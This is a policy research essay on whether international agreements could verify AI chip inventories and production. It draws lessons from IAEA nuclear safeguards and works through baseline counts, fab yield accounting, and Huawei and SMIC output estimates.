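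In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2 to verify that states' declarations were complete as well as correct. It could take some measures under its existing powers, such as using satellite images, but the rest required new agreements. This led to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which states adopt voluntarily on top of their safeguards agreements. Besides its nuclear material, a state with a protocol has to report on things such as uranium mines, factories that make enrichment equipment, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places and, with some qualifications, any other location in the country, usually with 24 hours' notice. At a suspected site they can wipe surfaces and test the samples for particles of uranium or plutonium.

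If the agency finds no sign that a state has diverted declared material or has undeclared material or activities, it can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that all the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Inspectors base this conclusion on a wide search for signs of a secret program, not on a calculated balance that would prove there is none. The work is slow, and Baker notes that for 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating 60 of the 132 states that had both kinds of agreement. Lyman reports that the agency's head of safeguards conceded that the protocol would not guarantee the discovery of every undeclared activity.

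### Reconstructing South Africa's production

South Africa enriched uranium for years outside any safeguards agreement, then declared its stock all at once. IAEA inspectors had to work out whether the declared stock was everything the country had ever made.

von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995), in *Nuclear verification in South Africa*, describe how the agency went about it. South Africa joined the treaty in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement that September. Four days later, the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the inventory was complete. A team of senior inspectors began work in November. They spent months measuring the material and comparing the accounts with operating records from the time. von Baeckmann and colleagues stress that the team depended on extensive cooperation from the South African authorities, who had to open closed plants and produce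 old records.

The inspectors had been working for 16 months when President F. W. de Klerk announced in March 1993 that South Africa had built a small nuclear arsenal and then destroyed it. The design and production work had covered seven devices. The agency added weapons specialists to the team and widened its task to include the former weapons program.

Inspectors can estimate how much highly enriched uranium a plant could have made by comparing the uranium-235 that went in with the uranium-235 that came out. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. An enrichment plant concentrates some of it in the product and leaves the rest in a much larger stream of depleted uranium. Suppose a plant processed 300 tonnes of natural uranium over its lifetime. If errors in old records or samples lead inspectors to overestimate the average uranium-235 content of the depleted stream by 0.01 percentage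 points, they will underestimate the amount in the product by about 30 kg, which is more than a significant quantity and enough for a weapon.

The inspectors eventually judged that South Africa's uranium-235 balance was consistent with the natural uranium fed into the plant, given the uncertainties in such data. This made the declaration plausible but did not rule out a small hidden stock. The IAEA drew the broader conclusion for South Africa only much later, according to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*. The agency did not draw that conclusion for any state before 1999, so South Africa must have waited at least eight years after its declaration, even though its government had given up its weapons and wanted the inspectors to succeed.

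### Where the leads came from

Baker reviewed the public record of nuclear verification up to 2023 and found no known attempt by a state to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site under a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Yet Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all pursued nuclear weapons by building secret facilities while they had such agreements, and the ordinary safeguards did not alert the IAEA to them. These states may have chosen secret facilities partly because the declared sites were well guarded. Good accounting can deter a state from diverting material from declared sites and still leave it other ways to build a bomb.

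Baker also examined what had led the agency to undeclared facilities in the four states where it had investigated them. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the leads came mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies, and in Iraq the inspectors had special powers from the Security Council. The agency's routine procedures did not provide the main lead in any of the four. Nearly all of these cases involved states without an Additional Protocol, so they are weak evidence about the stronger system under the protocol. That system has had little testing because few states are known to have tried to cheat under it, though a state that hid its program successfully would not appear in the record.

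North Korea is a partial exception. When inspectors first checked its declaration, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had reported. Accounting exposed this because the declared material and sites held evidence of the unreported processing. The agency still needed American intelligence to identify the undeclared sites. This is close to the weak form of the argument for tracking chips, in which a discrepancy prompts a search. The discovery did not stop the program, and after years of diplomacy North Korea built nuclear weapons.

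### How chips compare with nuclear material

An AI chip with a serial number is much more like a fuel assembly than like plutonium in a tank. If each chip has an identifier that is hard to copy, inspectors can aim for a discrepancy of zero, however many chips there are. The calculations for Rokkasho therefore do not apply to chips in data centers, and chip accounting is more promising than the worst nuclear cases suggest. The calculations may apply to some extent inside a fab, because the number of working chips on a wafer varies and inspectors can only estimate how many there should be until the chips have identifiers.

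The nuclear disputes over unexplained gaps are still relevant to chips, because clerical errors would replace measurement errors. If the registry had a wrong entry for one in 10,000 of 40 million chips, inspectors would have 4,000 discrepancies to resolve, most of them innocent. The IAEA let disputes go unresolved for years when the operator offered a reasonable explanation and the alternative was to accuse a cooperative government of cheating. Inspectors under a chip agreement would be tempted to do the same unless the agreement set a deadline for explaining missing chips and specified what would happen if a state missed it.

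It is harder to check that chips are genuine than to check nuclear fuel. Fuel assemblies give off radiation that inspectors can measure from outside, but a server full of dummy chips may look the same as a real one until somebody opens it or makes it run a test. Chips also leave no trace comparable to uranium particles. The IAEA took samples at three suspected sites in Iran and found processed uranium at all of them, which Iran struggled to explain. Baker sees no obvious equivalent of this kind of sampling for AI. If a state removed its servers from a warehouse before inspectors arrived, swabbing the shelves would tell them very little, so they would have to reach the right place while the chips were still there.

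Inspectors can check random samples of chips, so the number of chips may be less of an obstacle than it seems, even though nuclear inspectors work with far fewer sites and items. The IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, and Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centers would cost about the same or less. The estimate predates the production of most of today's chips and would need updating, but even several times that amount would be small next to the cost of the chips.

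Plutonium from the 1970s is still usable in a bomb, so an old error in a nuclear account never becomes harmless. Hidden chips, by contrast, matter less as companies make newer ones, unless the state hiding them can replenish its stock. But old chips that still work can do as many operations as before. If an agreement sets a fixed limit on computation, or if developers learn to train dangerous models with less of it, aging chips could matter for longer than their market value suggests.

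A state can also use diverted chips sooner than diverted nuclear material, which usually needs further processing. That processing gives inspectors more places to detect a violation, whereas chips need only servers, power, cooling and a building. The violation itself may then take some time, such as the 87 days in the earlier example of 100,000 hidden H100s. Inspectors would have to notice that chips were missing and find them within that period, so a yearly stocktaking would be too late. Iraq's plan for its declared uranium also relied on the time between inspections.

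Chips are easier to account for than nuclear material mainly because they are so hard to make. A state can mine new uranium, and ordinary safeguards agreements do not require accounts for the mines. The few companies that supply and run advanced fabs are mostly outside the state that inspectors would be checking, and they keep their own sales records. Inspectors in South Africa depended largely on the state's own records, whereas China, for example, could not change TSMC's records to conceal a past purchase. These records could help account for chips that already exist, though they would be less useful for chips that passed through several resellers. They would not help with a state's own chip production, such as Huawei's in China.

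Iraq's nuclear program shows the risk of relying too heavily on this advantage. The negotiators of the original safeguards agreements also expected secret production to be too difficult for most states, but Iraq used an inefficient, magnet-based enrichment method that others had given up. A state making chips in secret might accept older machines, low yields and high costs. It would still need a fab, which is much harder to build and supply than a set of magnets. The assumption that secret production is too difficult is therefore safer for chips than it was for uranium, but inspectors would have to keep testing it.

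The IAEA sometimes lets one kind of verification reduce the need for another. Once it has drawn the broader conclusion for a state, it may inspect some declared sites less often, reasoning that the state has no secret plant where diverted material could be used. Kuperman and colleagues think this is risky because it assumes that the agency can find every secret plant. Relying on chip tracking would reverse the order, because the accounts would become the reason to stop searching for secret sites. There is no nuclear precedent for that. States could rely on chip accounts instead of searching for hidden data centers only if they had other evidence that the accounts were complete at the start and that no secret fab was making more chips.

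## Whether the chips that already exist can be counted

Every later figure in the chip balance depends on the baseline inventory, so chips that inspectors miss in that inventory stay out of the accounts until someone happens to find them. In South Africa, inspectors reconstructed the output of the country's enrichment program from its operating records. For AI chips, they would have to reconstruct several years of worldwide sales by companies that had little reason to track a chip beyond its first buyer.

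Proponents of chip tracking acknowledge that existing chips are a weak point. Baker and colleagues concede that these chips would be hard to bring into a chain of custody, and Scher and Thiergart list centralizing and tracking them among the measures that governments would have to start early. The hard part is finding the chips, since inspectors have several ways to monitor an older chip once they know where it is. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could add network taps and power sensors to existing hardware, although chips with poor built-in security might need replacing before anyone could rely on their logs.

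### Why no complete record exists

Nvidia often sells its chips to server makers or distributors rather than to the company that will run them. It books the revenue when it delivers to that first buyer, as Epoch AI explains, and weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Nvidia tells investors roughly where its products end up. For the quarter ending in January 2026, it attributed a little over half of its data center revenue to its five largest cloud and internet customers, but that figure can't be used to locate any of the chips.

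Epoch AI knows of no full breakdown of who owns about a quarter of all Nvidia computing power. Many of the owners are "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and there are at least dozens of these companies. Others are national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI". These projects overlap heavily with the neoclouds and brought in 15% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2025.

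It is also not always clear who counts as the owner. Outside investors own part of Colossus 2, one of xAI's data centers in Memphis. Microsoft rents computing power from neoclouds and rents it out to its customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* handles such cases informally, which is fine for research. A chip registry would need a strict rule about who has to declare, because otherwise two companies might report the same chips, or each might assume that the other had reported them.

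Records are least complete for the oldest chips. Nvidia released the A100, the H100's predecessor, in 2020, but Epoch AI's sales data for it begin in early 2022. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 198,000 A100s (equivalent to about 62,000 H100s) before the United States restricted exports in October 2022. ChinaTalk considers this estimate one of its least certain.

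Nobody kept a central record of scrapped chips, which may be a bigger problem than the missing sales data. According to Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, Nvidia sold about 900,000 A100s between early 2022 and the end of 2023, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s. If their owners have since thrown out a third of them, the equivalent of about 94,000 H100s is missing for innocent reasons. A state with a hidden cluster of nearly that size could claim that its chips had been scrapped too. States will soon be able to make the same claim about newer chips. Nvidia had sold about 3.6 million H100s and H200s by the end of 2024, and a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be less than 3% of those.

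### How far apart the public estimates are

The quality of the estimates depends mostly on what the chips' owner publishes. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, reported how many GPUs and how much power capacity it had in the filings for its initial public offering. From those numbers and later power figures, Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave held between 811,000 and 866,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, a spread of less than 7%.

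Amazon and Google are much larger, but they do not disclose how much of their spending goes to Nvidia. Epoch AI attributes about 9% of Nvidia's 2025 data center revenue to each, and considers a share as low as 5% or as high as 15% unlikely. That is a wide range for anyone trying to find a hidden cluster. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of all AI computing power, so 1% of the computing power it had sold by the end of 2025 is about 120,000 H100-equivalents.

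Estimates for China are even less certain. Epoch AI's central estimate is that Chinese customers have legally bought Nvidia chips equivalent to 400,000 H100s since 2022. Its 90% interval for smuggled chips, in *Diversion and resale* (2026), runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents, and the width of that interval is more than three times the legal estimate. For Huawei's chips, Epoch AI had no revenue figures and warns readers not to take its intervals too literally.

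Estimates of China's share of the world total also differ. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that China had 15% of the computing power in their dataset of large clusters, against about 75% for the United States. ChinaTalk puts China's share at about an eighth. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief*, put it at about 10%, counting chips that have arrived there since 2022. These estimates don't strictly contradict each other, because they cover different dates and different sets of chips, but the difference between 10% and 15% of a stock of 20 million H100-equivalents is one million H100-equivalents.

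Inspectors with legal access to company records would get far more accurate counts than this for the large owners, whose holdings are uncertain only because they are confidential. Access would help much less where the records are scattered among dozens of resellers, or where somebody falsified them.

### Rebuilding the record

Inspectors would probably start with the makers' sales records. In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose collecting several years of these records from chip designers such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, and server companies such as Dell, Supermicro and Lenovo. They expect even a classified government program to have bought its chips through a traceable channel at some point.

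Inspectors could check the designers' totals against the foundry's. TSMC knows how many wafers it processed, and can multiply that by the working chips per wafer to get the number of chips it made. Outsiders can do this only roughly, because they have to estimate the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Epoch AI also notes that Nvidia and AMD report their unsold stock in dollars, not in chips. Nvidia's came to $21 billion at the end of 2025, or about 30% of a quarter's sales. Inspectors could ask for the real yields and count the chips in warehouses, so they could probably establish how many chips TSMC's customers ever received, but not where those chips are now.

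Sales records have one great advantage over the registry, because a random sample from them can include a chip that nobody declared. If inspectors pick 920 of 40 million serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, Baker's formula for registry checks gives them a 90% chance of picking at least one from a hidden cluster of 100,000.

Inspectors will also pick chips that are missing for innocent reasons. If owners have scrapped or resold 1% of all chips without leaving a trace, the sample will contain about nine of those chips and only two or three from the hidden cluster. Inspectors would have to investigate all of them, and the operator of the hidden cluster could give the same explanation as everyone else. The test works well only after someone has accounted for most of the innocent cases.

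Customs records can show flows that the makers' records miss. Stewart (2026) reported in an earlier issue of *The Epoch Brief* that trade data suggest smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Such data usually give the value of a shipment but not the serial numbers of the chips, and they are reliable only if shippers label their goods honestly. They also leave out chips that never crossed a border, such as those Huawei makes and sells inside China.

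Import records are more useful when inspectors can compare them with a physical count. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The comparison showed a gap of about 50,000 chips but did not show where they were, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them may have reached China.

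Tax records and company accounts would help least. Large companies publish their capital spending, but Amazon's figure includes retail warehouses, and none of the biggest buyers reports spending on AI chips separately. A tax authority could demand the list of equipment behind the total, but that list may omit servers the company has already written off. A government that wanted to hide its own cluster would also control the tax authority.

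These records would mainly be used to check what owners declare. Because five companies hold most of the world's AI chips, a few declarations would cover most of the baseline, and inspectors could visit the sites and count the chips. The remaining declarations would come from thousands of small owners. Some will forget to declare theirs, and others will have bought chips they were not supposed to have.

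An amnesty might bring in some of these chips. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal within China, as Epoch AI points out, so Chinese owners may worry less about their own police than about losing the chips or exposing their suppliers to American prosecutors. An amnesty would therefore achieve little without American participation. Scher and colleagues also suggest that governments buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who move them into a monitored facility. Governments could also buy broken chips cheaply and destroy them, leaving fewer chips that somebody might claim to have scrapped. Scher and colleagues rate these programs as very useful for finding small private clusters but only somewhat useful for checking on another state, since a government that is hiding chips on purpose will not sell them to inspectors.

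Rewards for information are better suited to that case. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblower programs as very useful in international verification for clusters of every size they consider, because even a secret project needs many staff. Baker and colleagues are more cautious, and say the effect depends on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Keeping unpowered chips in a warehouse requires very few accomplices.

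Servicing records could reveal chips that are in use, because owners send broken chips to the maker or a repair shop. Scher and colleagues therefore want investigators to watch the repair trade in China. They also propose that makers release software updates that report a chip's location and include security fixes to encourage owners to install them. Owners could refuse the updates, and a capable state could probably defeat them. Neither method would find a chip in storage or one that a state's own technicians maintain.

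Together, these methods should give a good estimate of how many chips were sold and a reliable list of the large sites. Some chips would still be unaccounted for because they had been scrapped, resold, smuggled or hidden, and inspectors often could not tell which. Scher and colleagues estimate that China alone has between 100,000 and 1 million smuggled H100s.

### Gathering the chips into monitored facilities

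The draft treaty's ban on clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities would make existing chips easier to count by limiting where they may legally be kept. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would give states 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities. Large data centers could stay where they are and become monitored sites. Smaller clusters above the limit would move into shared buildings, for their owners to use remotely. Each state would submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers, and would update it every 90 days. It would also give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified their destruction.

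This would make violations easier to recognize. Without such a rule, inspectors who come across 500 chips in an office building have to find out whether anyone declared them and what they are being used for. Under the draft, their presence there would itself be a violation.

In an appendix, Scher and colleagues estimate when authorities would have located clusters of each size, and how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations for a training run. They assume the chips run at half their peak eight-bit speed.

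| Size of cluster (H100-equivalents) | Located by | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |
| 1 | Never | 32 years |

The two time columns match closely, so authorities would find each cluster at about the moment it could break the limit by itself. But clusters working together could break it sooner. One hundred clusters of 100 chips, linked for distributed training, could in principle reach the limit in little more than a day, though slow connections between them would lengthen this considerably. Authorities would not find them all until day 100 under the timetable. The draft treats linked chips as one cluster even if they are in different buildings, which makes the arrangement illegal but does not help anyone find it. The timetable also conflicts with the 120-day deadline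 because it allows two years to find clusters of between 16 and 100 chips.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would leave some chips uncounted. They consider clusters of 100,000 chips easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably easy as well. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and think those of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Owners could legally keep up to 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, and states would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice if someone began combining such chips into larger clusters. A full register of single chips is possible, but they leave it out because they do not expect many loose chips to remain once authorities have listed all the clusters.

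That expectation may be right, but the evidence for it is thin. The estimate of how chips divide among clusters of different sizes extrapolates from the dataset by Pilz and colleagues, which covers AI supercomputers and so provides little information about clusters of 16 H100-equivalents. However, scattering chips would be inconvenient for a violator, because 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill 6,250 clusters of that size, each needing a room, power and someone to look after it.

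A state that deliberately withholds chips is a more serious problem, because the draft relies on each government to find the chips in its own territory. Foreign inspectors would observe the search, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be enough if the government is undermining it, so they also rely on intelligence agencies and challenge inspections. Even a plan this strict therefore depends on searching to establish its baseline.

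States would also have time to prepare, since an agreement would take months or years to negotiate. An annotated version of the draft, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discusses collecting the largest clusters first and the smaller ones later, and warns that delay could give states more chances to hide chips and set up secret data centers. Scher and colleagues want governments to start mapping each other's clusters before any agreement takes effect, and to send staff to the major data centers on the first day so that nobody can carry chips out. Inspectors could also reconcile sales from well before the talks began, so that a state that started hoarding during the negotiations would have to explain what happened to chips it once held openly.

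### Whether old chips stop mattering

One reply to all this is that a gap in the baseline will solve itself. Companies are making new chips so fast that any hidden stock soon becomes a tiny part of the total. If the world's computing power grows k-fold each year, then after t years

share of the hidden stock = starting share × k⁻ᵗ

Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives the newest figure for k, which is 2.6. Suppose a state has hidden 1% of a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, or 400,000. The hidden chips would make up 0.38% of the total after one year, 0.15% after two, and 0.06% after three. The share halves about every nine months. Growth has slowed somewhat, so older figures overstate the strength of the reply. At the average rate since 2022, 3.3-fold a year, the share would fall to 0.09% after two years instead of 0.15%.

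The decline may be faster for some purposes. Li finds that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, a starting share of 1% would fall to 0.05% after two years, though part of the improvement may come from software that would also help old chips.

Old chips also take up more space and use more electricity for the same work. Matching 100,000 H100s would take about 317,000 A100s. The A100s would draw about 127 megawatts at full power, compared with 70 megawatts for the H100s, not counting cooling and other equipment. A state that relied on chips from 2022 would have to hide a much larger building.

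The reply is sound if the danger is falling behind. A government worried about a rival's secret cluster may care mainly whether it could outmatch the government's own declared clusters, and a hidden stock that has shrunk from 1% of the world's computing power to 0.06% probably could not. An error in the baseline also happens only once, unlike an error at the fabs, which recurs every year.

Under an agreement that sets a fixed limit on computation, however, the share is irrelevant. The 400,000 hidden chips disappear only as they fail, and even if one in ten failed every year, about 292,000 would still work after three years. A careful owner could keep some in storage as spares. Commercial owners usually retire chips because newer ones are cheaper to run, a reason that would not apply to a state without access to new ones. Even commercial owners are in no hurry at present, and Epoch AI assumed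 that CoreWeave would retire no chips in 2026 because demand for older chips was still strong.

Meanwhile, better algorithms would make the surviving chips more useful. Suppose researchers halve the computation needed for a given result every year. After three years, the 292,000 remaining chips could do what would have taken more than 2.3 million at the start. In general, if a fraction *s* of the chips survives each year and algorithms become *a* times as efficient each year, the hidden stock's usefulness after *t* years is (*s* × *a*)ᵗ times what it was originally. With *s* = 0.9, it grows whenever algorithms improve by more than about 11% a year. Declared clusters would benefit from the same algorithms, so the hidden share still shrinks. But if a certain level of capability is dangerous in itself, the hidden chips get closer to it every year.

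Because of this concern, Scher and colleagues propose banning research on better training algorithms. They also set their limit on training runs below the level they consider dangerous, to allow for progress that happens despite the ban. With such a ban in force, *a* would be close to 1 and the hidden stock would slowly lose its value. But the safety of the baseline would then depend on the research ban, and inspectors might find it harder to check what researchers are working on than to count chips.

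The reply also depends on continued growth. Chip production has grown because companies are racing to train and run larger models, and an agreement that limited training would remove part of the reason to buy chips. Demand for running existing models might keep production high, but growth could well slow. If the world's stock grew by only 20% a year, a hidden share of 1% would fall only to 0.58% after three years. If production stopped, the share would stay at 1%, apart from the effect of chip failures. If states then destroyed half of their declared chips to reassure each other, it would rise to about 2%.

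## Whether every newly made chip can be counted

A hidden stock of old chips becomes less important only if inspectors record the new ones. If inspectors had missed 0.4% of the 26 million H100-equivalents sold in the year to September 2026, the missing chips would have been enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Counting at a declared fab

A fab takes in blank silicon wafers 300 mm across and spends months building circuits on them in layers. Inspectors can count the wafers. They can also work out how many dies each wafer carries, because the design fixes the size of the die. About 60 fit if each covers 800 mm², which is close to the largest that today's machines can print. What the wafer count does not show is how many of the dies work:

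working dies = wafers started × dies per wafer × yield

Suppose a fab starts 10,000 wafers a month for one AI chip, and each wafer holds 60 dies. The fab makes 7.2 million dies a year, and at a yield of 70%, 5.04 million of them work. If the operator reports a yield of 67%, only 4.824 million are recorded, leaving 216,000 working dies uncounted. If each became a chip as powerful as an H100, they would fill two clusters of 100,000 chips.

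Inspectors would struggle to prove that 67% was false. Yields change as engineers improve a process, and they fall steeply as dies get larger, because a bigger die is more likely to contain a flaw. In the simplest model:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

In an example from Epoch AI, if Huawei's 137 mm² phone chip has a yield of 70%, an 800 mm² die made on the same process would have a yield of about 12%. At yields that low, an operator could hide a large share of its output by understating the yield by a few percentage points. Reporting 12% when the true yield was 15% would conceal a fifth of the working dies.

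A second count further along the production line narrows the uncertainty. Suppose each chip in the first example needs six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), supplied by another company. The 4.82 million chips the fab recorded would use about 28.9 million stacks, and finishing the other 216,000 would take another 1.3 million. If inspectors can account for all but 0.5% of the reported stacks, they could overlook about 145,000, enough for 24,000 chips. The second count therefore reduces the uncertainty from 216,000 chips to 24,000 without a better measurement of the yield.

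Packaging plants offer a similar check, but they spoil some chips too. Epoch AI assumes that a fifth of Huawei's earlier AI chips failed at that stage. The count can also miss memory that is shipped as part of a finished chip. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that suppliers got HBM into China attached to chips that did not work, presumably for the sake of the memory. An inspector who only matched HBM stacks to packaged chips would have recorded that memory as used.

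Inspectors could avoid estimating the yield if they counted the rejected dies as well. Fabs test their dies, and inspectors can still count, retest and destroy the ones that fail. In the example, the working dies and the rejects would have to add up to 7.2 million. If an operator labelled 216,000 good dies as rejects and took them away, the reject pile would be short by that number. If the operator left them in the pile to collect later, about one in eleven rejects would work, and inspectors who retested 49 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Some working rejects could be testing mistakes, so inspectors would need a larger sample before accusing anyone. Even so, counting the rejects would make a fab much more like a store of fuel assemblies than a plutonium plant.

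It would also put inspectors inside a working fab with access to its test results, which companies guard closely. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a version of this for security processors that would enforce rules on AI chips. Someone other than the manufacturer would test these processors, ideally an international body or several states.

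### Sensors, purchases and exits

Baker's 2023 annex adds checks that depend less on the operator's figures. Sensors on the lithography machines could count each time a wafer passes through. Each wafer passes through many times, so inspectors would divide the total by the number of passes the chip design requires. The fab's purchases of blank wafers and chemicals would provide another estimate. Inspectors would also compare the building with its declared floor plan to look for secret rooms.

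These checks show how much silicon a fab has processed, but not which chips it made. The same production lines also make phone chips, and Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether raw materials are specific enough to AI to be worth tracking.

Baker would also monitor everything that leaves the fab, as arms inspectors once did at missile plants. Scher and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of designated factories and weigh, and sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. Dies are much easier to smuggle out. A bare die of 800 mm² weighs about 1.4 grams, so 100,000 of them weigh about 145 kg and would fit in the trunk of a car. In a modern fab, wafers travel in sealed carriers that the plant's software tracks from machine to machine. Its records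 would make counting easy if the operator were honest, but a dishonest one could alter them.

Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start work in fabs within a year, using cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors also take sample chips from the line midway through production. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues are more cautious in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2026), concluding that no single technique gives enough protection and that several have to be combined, though they are mainly concerned with tampering rather than under-reported output. Baker estimates that inspections would be affordable, assuming inspectors can check a fab's output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher.

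### Article VI of the draft treaty

Under Article VI of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication until it is installed in a declared cluster. They would monitor the plants that make logic dies and HBM, as well as testing, packaging and assembly. If they could not monitor a plant, it would have to stop making AI chips until they could. They would also oversee any plant that closed or switched to other products.

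The draft treaty is stricter about sales of chip-making equipment than about sales of chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other if the treaty's technical body approved and tracked the sale. To sell chip-making equipment, they would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, which at first means the United States and China. Scher and colleagues reason that a chip is useful for a few years, but a fab can keep making new ones for much longer. They worry that a state could join, build up its fabs and then withdraw. The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year, so that no state could stockpile them before leaving.

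The draft leaves the hardest details, including the definition of an AI chip and the methods of monitoring, to unwritten annexes. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognize today's AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main operation in AI. But Huawei already sells an AI chip that probably has no HBM, so HBM is becoming a less reliable sign.

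If monitoring proved impossible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning AI chip production altogether. Inspectors would no longer have to estimate yields, because any new AI chip would be a violation. But they would still have to visit the fabs that make phone chips to check that those fabs made nothing else.

### A true count with a false buyer

TSMC made large numbers of AI dies that ended up with Huawei, although US export controls barred Huawei from buying them. According to Epoch AI, Huawei bought about $500 million of wafers in 2024 through a shell company, Sophgo. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million dies. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, uses two dies, so this was enough for about 1.45 million chips before packaging losses. Even if each chip had only half the computing power of an H100, together they would match about seven clusters of 100,000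 H100s.

Inspectors counting wafers and dies at TSMC would have found nothing wrong. The fab processed the wafers it reported, and the dies went to a paying customer. The only false information was the identity of the real buyer. Inspectors could have discovered this by asking Sophgo to show them the dies, but only if the registry listed the dies as parts of AI chips. A foundry makes chips from the designs its customers submit, and *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says fabs had found it hard to tell when a customer misdescribed a chip's performance.

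The US government responded in January 2025 with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. A fab may need a license to export any logic chip made on a process of 16 nanometres or finer, unless a government-approved designer or packaging company attests to the chip's performance. The rule covers many chips that have nothing to do with AI, because the fab can't rely on the customer's description. CSIS doubts that the responsible agency has the capacity to enforce it. Eight months after the rule's announcement, Patel and colleagues still believed that Huawei was getting network switches and data center processors from TSMC through shell companies.

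A chip agreement could go further and have inspectors compare each large die with a list of approved designs. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests locking manufacturing machines so they can make only an approved design, and having an international representative authorize any change. This would make it much harder to make an AI die and declare it as another product. It would also require every company that uses an advanced fab, including makers of phones and military electronics, to show its designs to inspectors.

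### Production under one government

Huawei has nearly used up its foreign parts and increasingly depends on Chinese ones. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's leading foundry, makes the dies. The main Chinese suppliers of memory are CXMT and the smaller XMC. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025:

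| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Probably ordinary low-power memory from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These chips add up to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The share reaches 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative and its breakdown by chip uncertain.

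Other estimates for 2026 differ widely. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer than a million chips that year because it would run short of HBM, with CXMT's supply enough for only 250,000 to 300,000. Bloomberg's sources gave figures of 600,000 910C chips and up to 1.6 million dies across all of Huawei's AI chips, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Patel and colleagues had dismissed ordinary memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei then designed the 950PR for a part of the work that needs less memory bandwidth. Inspectors who relied on HBM to check the number of chips would have missed half of Huawei's 2026 output.

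Even the source of Huawei's memory is unclear. In *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, Downing (2026) reported in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume and that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming a supplier. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that CXMT and XMC would supply enough memory for 240,000 chips. A count would also have to include Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which competes with Huawei for SMIC's wafers and, according to Tom's Hardware, aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026.

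A small part of SMIC's capacity could supply a hidden cluster. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate that SMIC can process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Suppose the state secretly reserves 1% of the 2026 capacity, or 7,200 wafers a year. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two 400 mm² dies, and each wafer holds about 143 of them. At the defect rate from the phone chip example, about 35% of the dies would work, which is enough for about 180,000 chips. Each chip has about half the computing power of an H100, so together they would match about 90,000 H100s. The state would also need memory for them, which is currently harder to get than the dies.

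SMIC's slow production would make the count harder. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend chip, compared with about three months at TSMC for similar processes. If SMIC started 20,000 wafers a month for AI chips, about 160,000 wafers would be unfinished at any time. Inspectors would have to count those too, or an operator could claim that missing chips were still in production.

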